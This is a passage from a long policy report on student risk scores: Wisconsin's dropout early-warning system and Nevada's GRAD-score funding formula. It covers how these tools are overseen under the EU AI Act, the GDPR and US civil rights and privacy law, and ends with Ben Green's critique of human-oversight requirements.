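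A spokesperson for Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction declined to answer The Markup's questions about the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) and gave no reason. She sent a short statement defending the system. When the reporters followed up with their findings, she replied that they had "a fundamental misunderstanding of how this system works" but did not say what they had misunderstood.

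### Freedom to ignore a label, and to reuse it

The strongest evidence of human control in Wisconsin is that no school had to use DEWS, and Milwaukee, the state's largest district, did not. Clune and Knowles also write that many schools knew their own lists of at-risk students differed from the DEWS list and paid attention to the differences. Defenders of early warning hope schools will use a second source of information in this way. But the evidence is informal feedback, reported in a paper whose coauthor built the system, so it can't show how many schools compared the lists or how well they did so.

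The same freedom let schools use the labels for purposes the state had not intended, as in Racine's "Violence Free Zone" program, described earlier. The state had trained the model to predict graduation, not violence or disruption, so a quiet student with low test scores and several changes of school could easily be labeled high-risk. The state had also chosen its threshold to produce a workable list of students who might need help, and a school has no reason to think the same threshold suits a decision to take a student out of class.

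Racine had stopped using DEWS by 2023, which shows that staff there could reverse the decision to use it. The state had little say in that choice. Clune and Knowles note that the state's authority over DEWS did not extend to making schools comply, so it could not easily hold a district to the intended use except by cutting off the data.

The Tampa Bay Times reported in November 2020 that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of 420 schoolchildren who it thought might become criminals. To make the list, the office combined school records of grades, attendance and discipline with child-welfare records and its own files. A child could attract attention for getting a D or an F, or for having been abused. The office said it used the list to offer children help, but it had not told them or their parents about it, and the school superintendent said he hadn't known it existed.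 The school district later restricted the office's access to student records.

Better training for counselors would not have prevented this. Any counselor could have said that a poor grade is a good reason to offer tutoring but a very weak reason to suspect a future crime. Nobody asked them, because the people responsible for the records did not know that someone else was using those records to make decisions.

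In January 2016, the student newspaper at Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, The Mountain Echo, reported on a plan by the university's president, Simon Newman, to survey new students and use the answers to help identify those likely to leave. The survey's introduction assured students that there were no wrong answers. Newman wanted 20 to 25 students to leave before the September date when the university counted its enrollment for federal statistics, because students who left before then would not lower its retention rate.

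Wang and colleagues cite the university as one that used predictions to remove students, but the newspaper described a plan that stalled after staff objected. The staff understood what the list was for, and Newman needed their cooperation to produce it. Few counselors reading a DEWS label had either advantage. Resistance still had consequences. Within weeks of the report, the provost, who had opposed the plan, lost his post, and the university fired two professors, one of them the newspaper's adviser. It later offered to reinstate both, and Newman resigned at the end of February.

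### How Nevada's score becomes money

In Nevada, a student's GRAD score affects a district's budget without anyone at the school making a decision. The score can change daily, but only its value on the October count date affects funding. The next year, the district receives an extra 35% of the state's base amount, or $3,294 in fiscal year 2025, for each student counted as at-risk.

A principal who knows that a student is in trouble can't add that student to the count of at-risk students. *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (2026), a statement from the public-school advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, describes a homeless student who did not qualify, perhaps because the school had worked hard to keep the student on track and had succeeded.

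GRAD scores can be used without this arrangement. According to Education Week (2024), districts and schools in several other states use them to pick out individual students for extra attention. Staff there can disagree with a score and act on their own view. In Nevada, staff can decide how to spend the money but not which students bring it in.

School administrators influence the count mainly through data entry, and many may not realize it. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* (2024) reports on an evaluation of the formula by the Guinn Center, a nonprofit research group. Some principals told the center they didn't know which facts the score used, so their schools may not have been recording the right ones. The cutoff was then 72, so a student with that score on the count date could bring in about $3,000, while a student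 with a 73 brought in nothing. In Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, a legislator named Torres warns that schools may be leaving out information and that "even a small change" can decide whether they get the money.

Infinite Campus disputes that its algorithm is secret. District officials can see their students' scores in real time, and the list of factors is public, but the weight of each factor is not. Keeping the weights secret makes the score harder to manipulate. A district that knew exactly how many absences would push a student below the cutoff would have a financial reason to let the student miss that many days. But without the weights, as Anna Colquitt of the Guinn Center pointed out, school leaders can't easily tell what kind of help a student with a low score needs.

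State officials have also had trouble finding out how the score is calculated. Race and gender were among the factors when Nevada first used it, according to the Great Basin Sun. In November 2025, when the state had been using the score to distribute money for more than a year, the Nevada Commission on School Funding heard that boys were more likely than girls to be classified as at-risk. Its *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) records that this started a discussion of the legal and ethical problems of including gender in a proprietary algorithm.

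### The case for targeting

Nevada used to count students as at-risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, a measure that the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2024) called "overly broad." The criticism is fair because, according to Tanner and colleagues, 82% of Nevada students were in the lunch program in 2023–24, and when that many students share the extra money, none of them can get much.

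The new definition reduced the number of at-risk students from more than 240,000 to about 63,000. The extra money for each student rose from about $300 to almost $3,000, according to The Nevada Independent. On these rounded figures, total at-risk funding rose from about $72 million to $189 million a year, so the state was not simply saving money by shrinking the group. A school can do little with $300, but $3,000 for each of 30 students would pay for a tutor.

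The money also goes disproportionately to struggling schools. In 2023–24, a third of the students at schools with the state's lowest rating counted as at-risk, compared with less than 5% at schools with the highest. The rate was 46% among Black students and 9% among White students. Critics in Wisconsin saw the unequal labels as a burden on Black students, but in Nevada the label brings money, so districts that enroll many Black students get more support, provided that the score correctly identifies who needs it. Tanner and colleagues assumed this without testing it.

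### Whether the cutoff followed the budget

Critics think the state decided how many students it wanted to pay for and then defined need to fit that number. Educate Nevada Now's *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students* says the group raised this fear in 2020, before the state had eligibility figures. Educate Nevada Now (2024) testified to the funding commission in January that the formula "essentially worked backwards" from a number of students the education department wanted to serve. The group also said that when it had asked whether the state could widen eligibility over time, officials implied that this would upset the machine learning. But changing the cutoff is simple and doesn't change the score.

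The wording of the law partly supports the critics. According to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, an at-risk student is one "within the quintile" of students most in need of help to graduate. A fifth of students will always meet this definition, whether students' chances of graduating improve or worsen across the state, so the number of at-risk students can't measure how much need there is.

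That doesn't prove that the budget determined the choice of a fifth. The figure could also have come from a widely used model of school support in the department's slides, in which at least 80% of students need only ordinary teaching and the rest need something more. Any program with limited money also has to set a cutoff. The critics' better point is about honesty, since a state that defines the group by a fixed share can say that it has "fully funded" its at-risk students however many others need help.

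Educate Nevada Now prefers direct certification, which automatically counts students whose families receive certain kinds of public assistance. It estimates that 90,000 to 100,000 students would qualify, compared with about 60,000 now. Funding them at the 2025 rate would cost $296–329 million a year instead of about $200 million. If the total stayed at $200 million, funding would be $2,000 to $2,200 per student. Most states define risk mainly by family poverty, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025). Direct certification is also automatic, so it would not restore staff judgment, but a district could check the count and explain it to a parent.

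### Budgets that move with the score

Tanner and colleagues found that Nevada's statewide count of at-risk students fell by only 4%, from 63,047 in 2022–23 to 60,793 in 2023–24. But 47% of the students in the first group no longer brought in at-risk money a year later. The scores of 27% had changed, 17% had left Nevada's public schools, and 3% had moved into another funding category.

These changes nearly canceled out in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, where the count of at-risk students fell by only 49 from 53,670. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, the count fell by 1,833 from 5,057, or 36%, which amounts to about $6 million a year at the 2025 rate. Under direct certification, Washoe's count would have fallen by 7%. If a district lays off a third of the reading specialists it hired with at-risk money, it can't count on rehiring them the next year.

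Educate Nevada Now reported in May 2026 that Clark County's school district, which had fared well earlier, had recently lost $36 million in at-risk funding. At the 2025 rate, that corresponds to nearly 11,000 students.

The group also criticizes the formula for punishing success, because a student who improves with extra help can rise above the cutoff and stop bringing in the money that paid for that help. This must happen to some students, as it would under any measure that responds to how students are doing. Others lose the label without improving. If enough scores elsewhere in the state fall, the cutoff might drop from 72 to 71, and a student who stays at 72 no longer qualifies. Tanner and colleagues did not separate these two cases.

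Educate Nevada Now overstates its case when it says that 17,000 students lost support in a single year. Those students lost their at-risk label, but the money attached to the label goes to districts, which don't have to spend it on the labeled students. Some of the 17,000 may have kept their tutors, and others may never have had one.

### Nevada's position in late 2026

People with authority over the formula have wanted to change it since at least March 2024, when the funding commission voted to remove the fixed fifth from the law and let the State Board of Education set the number of at-risk students every two years. The fifth was still in the law in May 2026, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026). Removing it was then one of four possible subjects for the single bill that the commission may request for the 2027 legislative session.

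A 2025 law required Nevada to re-evaluate its at-risk indicator. By October 2025, a subcommittee of the State Board was examining alternatives such as direct certification, homelessness and foster care, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025). In April 2026, the commission voted to recommend counting students in the year when districts receive the money, instead of the year before. This would tie funding more closely to current enrollment, but districts would have less notice of a fall in their at-risk count.

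The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in April the group reviewing the at-risk formula was still waiting for data on whether current spending was helping, which it expected in June or July. Tanner and colleagues studied the package of support that follows when a school gets the state's lowest rating, not the effect of at-risk funding. In Clark County, that package raised math scores by 0.33 standard deviations for all students and by 0.20 for at-risk students, though the evidence for the second figure is weaker.

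*What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (Hernandez, 2026) reported on November 22, 2026, that district and state officials were proposing changes to the formula to steady funding for districts with falling enrollment. By then, more than two and a half years had passed since the commission's vote on the fifth. Elected and appointed officials control Nevada's score, but they can change its use only through committees and legislative sessions, while the score redirects money every year.

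### Lost control, or control that never existed

Human control can erode only if staff once had it. In a typical account of automation bias, staff check a new system carefully, find that it is usually right, and gradually stop checking. Testing this in a school would require following one office for years and comparing how it handled wrong labels at the start and at the end. The Wisconsin evidence covers different schools at single points in time, so it can't show whether any of them became less careful.

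The snapshots suggest that much of the control was missing from the beginning. The state launched DEWS after failing to get money for struggling districts. By 2016 principals clearly needed guidance, and superintendents were still describing the same lack of it in 2023. Racine, the only district whose practice visibly changed, became more cautious.

Nevada is a clearer example of lost human control. Staff had no discretion under the old lunch measure either, since a student met the rules or didn't. But a school secretary could look up the rules and see why a student counted, and a parent could dispute the answer. The state gave up these checks for closer targeting when it adopted the GRAD score, and it has not published evidence of how accurate the targeting is.

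Wisconsin's officials had always been able to switch the system off, and they eventually did so in October 2023. The pause came less than six months after The Markup's investigation and about three weeks after García Mathewson reported on the civil rights criticism. The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered, but the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) said only, in its letter to district administrators, that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of school staff and students.

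The letter contained nothing about race, false alarms or the 2021 analysis. The department advised districts to keep using local data to prevent dropout. Counselors who had found the list useful lost it mid-semester. Those who had already acted on that year's labels did not learn from the letter that they might need to recheck some of them.

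## Legal duties of human oversight and whether they work

Wisconsin counselors could set aside any risk label, but no federal law entitled them to the time, training or information they needed to judge one. European Union law imposes duties of this kind, although they may not cover a system like DEWS. American law deals mainly with how schools may treat students of different races and who may see student records.

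### Dropout scores under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In education, it lists four such uses:

- deciding admissions, or assigning students to institutions and programs
- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing the level of education a student should receive or can enter
- detecting cheating in tests

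The list is exhaustive and doesn't include predicting dropout, so a dropout score is high-risk only if it serves one of the four listed purposes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggests that a score meant only to inform staff is not high-risk. Under the draft, software that tracks students' engagement and progress and gives teachers insights is not high-risk because it generally makes no final decision about a student's path. DEWS, used as Wisconsin intended, is similar, but the draft describes support during ordinary teaching, while DEWS predicted how a student's time in high school would end.

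The same score could be high-risk if its developer intended it for something else:

| Intended purpose | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Showing staff which students may need a conversation | Not high-risk |
| Recommending a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |
| Assigning students to a separate program within a school | High-risk |
| Deciding who is eligible for a scholarship | High-risk |

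A system keeps its classification even if a counselor makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that perform minor tasks, such as sorting applications by grade level, but not systems that profile people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, which is what a dropout score does. However, profiling only rules out the exemption and doesn't put a system on the list.

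The classification depends on the purpose the developer states, so a company could sell a score as a way to start conversations, and a school could then use it to keep students out of advanced mathematics. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties, including documenting how the model works. A school could hardly document how a model it bought works, and it might not realize that it had to.

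Simple checklists probably fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A school that barred every student with 18 absences from taking an advanced class would have no duties under the Act, though the rule could do as much harm as a machine-learned score.

The draft isn't binding. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

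### What the Act requires of developers and schools

Article 14 sets out the duty of human oversight. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
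- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

To understand the limits of a dropout score used to place students in classes, the people overseeing it should know how many flagged students graduate anyway. To interpret the score correctly, they should also know whether it already reflects family income.

The school also has duties under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." The text doesn't mention time, but a counselor with one hour for 80 names could reasonably argue that support includes it. When a high-risk system helps make decisions about people, the school must tell them. Townsend and Newton, who learned about DEWS from a journalist, had no such protection. A public authority must also check that the system is in an EU database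 and may not use it if it isn't.

Schools must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is far too short to check a prediction made four years before graduation. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could insist on longer, although European data protection law limits how long schools may keep personal data. Even complete logs might record only that a counselor opened a label, not what she did about it.

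None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. Students who started a four-year high school in fall 2026 could graduate before the school's existing system had to comply.

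The 2026 regulation also softened a general duty on developers and users of AI, who must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Another change lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This could help students, because an education authority could check a dropout score for unequal errors even if the score isn't high-risk.

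In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that Article 14 should not place the duty to make staff aware of automation bias on developers alone. Developers control what the screen shows, but over-reliance also depends on how people work, which the school controls. A developer can add a warning next to a risk label but can't reduce a counselor's caseload. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring training and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

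They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a machine requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Regulators could look for over-reliance across many students instead. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle such requirements.

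### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to schools. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much less certain that early-warning systems fall outside Article 22 just because a counselor decides what happens to the student.

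The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a German woman whose loan application was refused after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

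The court rejected that defense in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling.
3. The score affected people significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. A low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Producing the score was therefore an automated decision in itself. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or the person gives explicit consent.

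The court was concerned that people would otherwise have nobody to turn to, because SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The same problem arises when a state calculates a risk score and a school acts on it.

The outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks used the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out. A similar case about schools would depend on what staff do with the labels. Suppose an education ministry sends risk labels to two schools, which use them to decide who may take advanced mathematics. At the first school, counselors exclude 95 of every 100 high-risk students, usually without looking at anything else, so the label probably counts as the decision. At the second, counselors exclude 55 of every 100 after reading each file and talking to teachers, so the label probably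 doesn't. The judgment doesn't set a percentage above which a label counts as the decision.

A court would need more than the rate of agreement to decide whether the label determined the outcome. Counselors at the first school might have excluded nearly all the same students for failing grades even without the label. Counselors at the second might exclude almost every flagged student from a poor family but few of the other flagged students. The label could then determine the outcome only for poor students.

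Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how significantly the decision affects the student. An invitation to talk or an offer of tutoring probably falls short, so the article would mostly allow the uses that defenders of early warning have in mind. Exclusion from an advanced class could well be significant enough. In Nevada, where nobody approves each student's classification, a court applying the same test would first have to decide whether money paid to a district significantly affects the student it is paid for.

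If Article 22 applied to a public school's label, the ministry would normally need a law that authorized the label and protected students, at least by letting them obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Students could also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved." Using ethnic origin or health data would require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The GDPR's introductory text adds that a decision covered by Article 22 "should not concern a child." That text guides interpretation but isn't binding. It would still make a system for 13-year-olds harder to defend.

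Under the SCHUFA judgment, careful human review can keep a score outside Article 22. This gives agencies a reason to review scores carefully, but also a reason to make review look careful only on paper. A signature on every file does not show which they have done.

### Race and unequal errors in American law

The "narrowly tailored" test in Woelfel's argument comes from the Constitution's equal protection clause, which limits how American public schools may use race. A well-intentioned policy can still fail the test. In 2007, in *Parents Involved*, the Supreme Court struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that assigned students partly by race to keep schools integrated. In 2023, it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

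Neither case involved a prediction. A state could argue that race was one of more than 40 facts in a model and affected only who was offered help. But courts also ask whether an approach that ignores race would work about as well, and the studies of race as an input described earlier suggest that it often would.

This makes it harder to repair a biased score. Adjusting scores separately for Black and White students might bring the scores closer to real graduation rates, but the state would be treating students differently by race. Measuring the errors by race is much safer legally because it doesn't change any student's score.

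If a state removes race from its model, a constitutional challenge is unlikely to succeed, even if the model's errors remain very unequal. Since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976, a challenger has had to prove a discriminatory purpose as well as an unequal effect.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which includes almost all public schools. For decades, agencies' regulations under Title VI also covered neutral policies with unjustified unequal effects, known as disparate impact, some of which the Constitution did not cover. After the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, however, students could not sue under those regulations and depended on federal agencies to enforce them.

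The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026, eliminating rules that went back more than 60 years, according to *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026). The Education Department cites an April 2025 order by President Trump that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts."

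Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated*, explain that the Department of Education's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination. They expected a legal challenge to the rule. In the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), sixty civil rights and education groups called on the department to restore the old provision.

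After the change, students can still sue over intentional discrimination. This is the most direct complaint against DEWS, because the state deliberately feeds each student's race into the model. But if the state removed race and the system still wrongly flagged far more Black graduates than White ones, that gap alone would no longer give the federal civil rights office grounds to act. The gap could still serve as evidence of intent, and state civil rights laws still apply, though their protection varies.

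Schools still have a reason to audit for such gaps. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department's rule is in tension with the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

### Student records and state rules

The main federal law on student privacy, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, governs access to records, not the quality of predictions. Parents, and students once they turn 18, may inspect a student's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate or misleading ones. A risk score that a school keeps about a named student would probably count as an education record.

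FERPA doesn't require schools to test their risk scores, explain them or disclose that they exist. Parents who don't know about a score are unlikely to ask for it. A parent could have a wrong absence count corrected, which might change the score. But the right to correct records doesn't cover judgments such as grades, so it might not help a parent who thinks a correctly calculated score is unfair.

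Under FERPA, schools generally need consent to share student records with outsiders. Exceptions for staff with a legitimate educational interest, contractors doing the school's work, and state agencies evaluating education programs let most early-warning systems operate without asking families. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families can't sue under FERPA, so their remedy is a complaint to the Education Department.

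State privacy laws mostly restrict what companies do with student data. California's 2014 law, for instance, bars companies from using the data for targeted advertising or from building profiles for purposes unrelated to school. A dropout score serves a school purpose, so such a law does little to limit it.

Some states have begun to regulate AI in schools more directly. Tennessee in 2024 and Ohio in 2025 passed laws requiring school districts to adopt AI policies, but a district's policy can cover chatbots and homework and omit risk scores. Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to the European approach. As passed, it covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about educational opportunities, and it let people appeal to a human reviewer. Legislators postponed its effective date in 2025.

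### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green doubts that laws requiring human oversight protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, as the GDPR does. Others explicitly allowed officials to depart from an algorithm's advice, and a third group required human involvement to be "meaningful."

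He found that all three assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they usually can't. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by adding a person who approves everything. Officials who are free to depart from an algorithm's advice often do so in the wrong cases. Measures meant to make oversight meaningful, such as explanations, had not reliably improved people's decisions.

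Green thinks such policies can therefore do harm, by making flawed algorithms easier to adopt and shifting the blame for their errors to staff. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

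Whether human oversight of a dropout score appears to work could depend on what the agency compares. Suppose a district makes three lists of 60 ninth graders each before offering any help, then checks at the end of the year how many students on each list fell short of the credits they needed. The list based on the risk score alone includes 24 of these students, the list from counselors who see the score includes 25, and the list from counselors who don't see it includes 27. A vendor could truthfully say that human oversight improved on the algorithm, even though counselors would find more struggling students without the software. The agency would need to compare counselors who see the score with both the score alone and counselors who don't see it, since improving on the score alone doesn't justify buying the software.

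Green's proposal could keep schools from using a list that would get help to students who need it, if it required strong evidence for every new tool and none for existing practice. Schools have rarely tested counselors' unaided judgment, which may be worse than a simple score. This objection is persuasive when a false alarm leads to a conversation, but much weaker when a label can keep a student out of a class, because the student is then harmed if a tool the agency was unsure about turns out to be wrong.

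### Designing better oversight

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most agencies have never seriously tried it. Wisconsin gave many schools a list and little training, so its experience doesn't show what a well-prepared counselor could do. Oversight might work better if agencies trained staff, showed them the system's inputs, had them record the reasons for their decisions, and audited how they used the labels.

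Training would need to cover the actual error rates. A counselor who hears "high risk" may assume that most such students will fail, when only about three in ten will not graduate on time. Article 14 envisages warning staff about automation bias, but many school staff already ignore the labels, and a general warning against trusting them could make that worse. Training should therefore also include cases in which the label was right and the counselor's first impression was wrong.

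If staff can see a model's inputs, they can correct a wrong absence count and avoid counting poverty again when the model already includes it. The British tutors in Olney and colleagues' study preferred facts like these to the predictions, but the study didn't test whether seeing the facts led to better decisions.

Requiring staff to give reasons only when they depart from a label makes disagreement more work than agreement, which can discourage them from correcting errors. A school that wants independent judgment should ask for a reason either way. At three minutes per student, this would take less than an hour for the 18 flagged ninth graders in the earlier caseload example. The school should also ask staff for reasoned judgments about a random sample of unflagged students, because otherwise nobody will have to consider the ones the model missed.

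An audit could then compare counselors' reasons for setting aside labels across groups of students. If counselors often write "supportive family" to set aside a better-off student's label, but rarely for poor students with similar records, that is a sign of selective adherence. Later graduation data would show whether "supportive family" was a good reason.

The American high school trials described earlier offer little evidence on this because they measured students' results, not whether staff became better at telling correct flags from incorrect ones. A school system that relies on these measures to meet a legal duty would therefore have to gather that evidence itself, which is close to what Green proposes.
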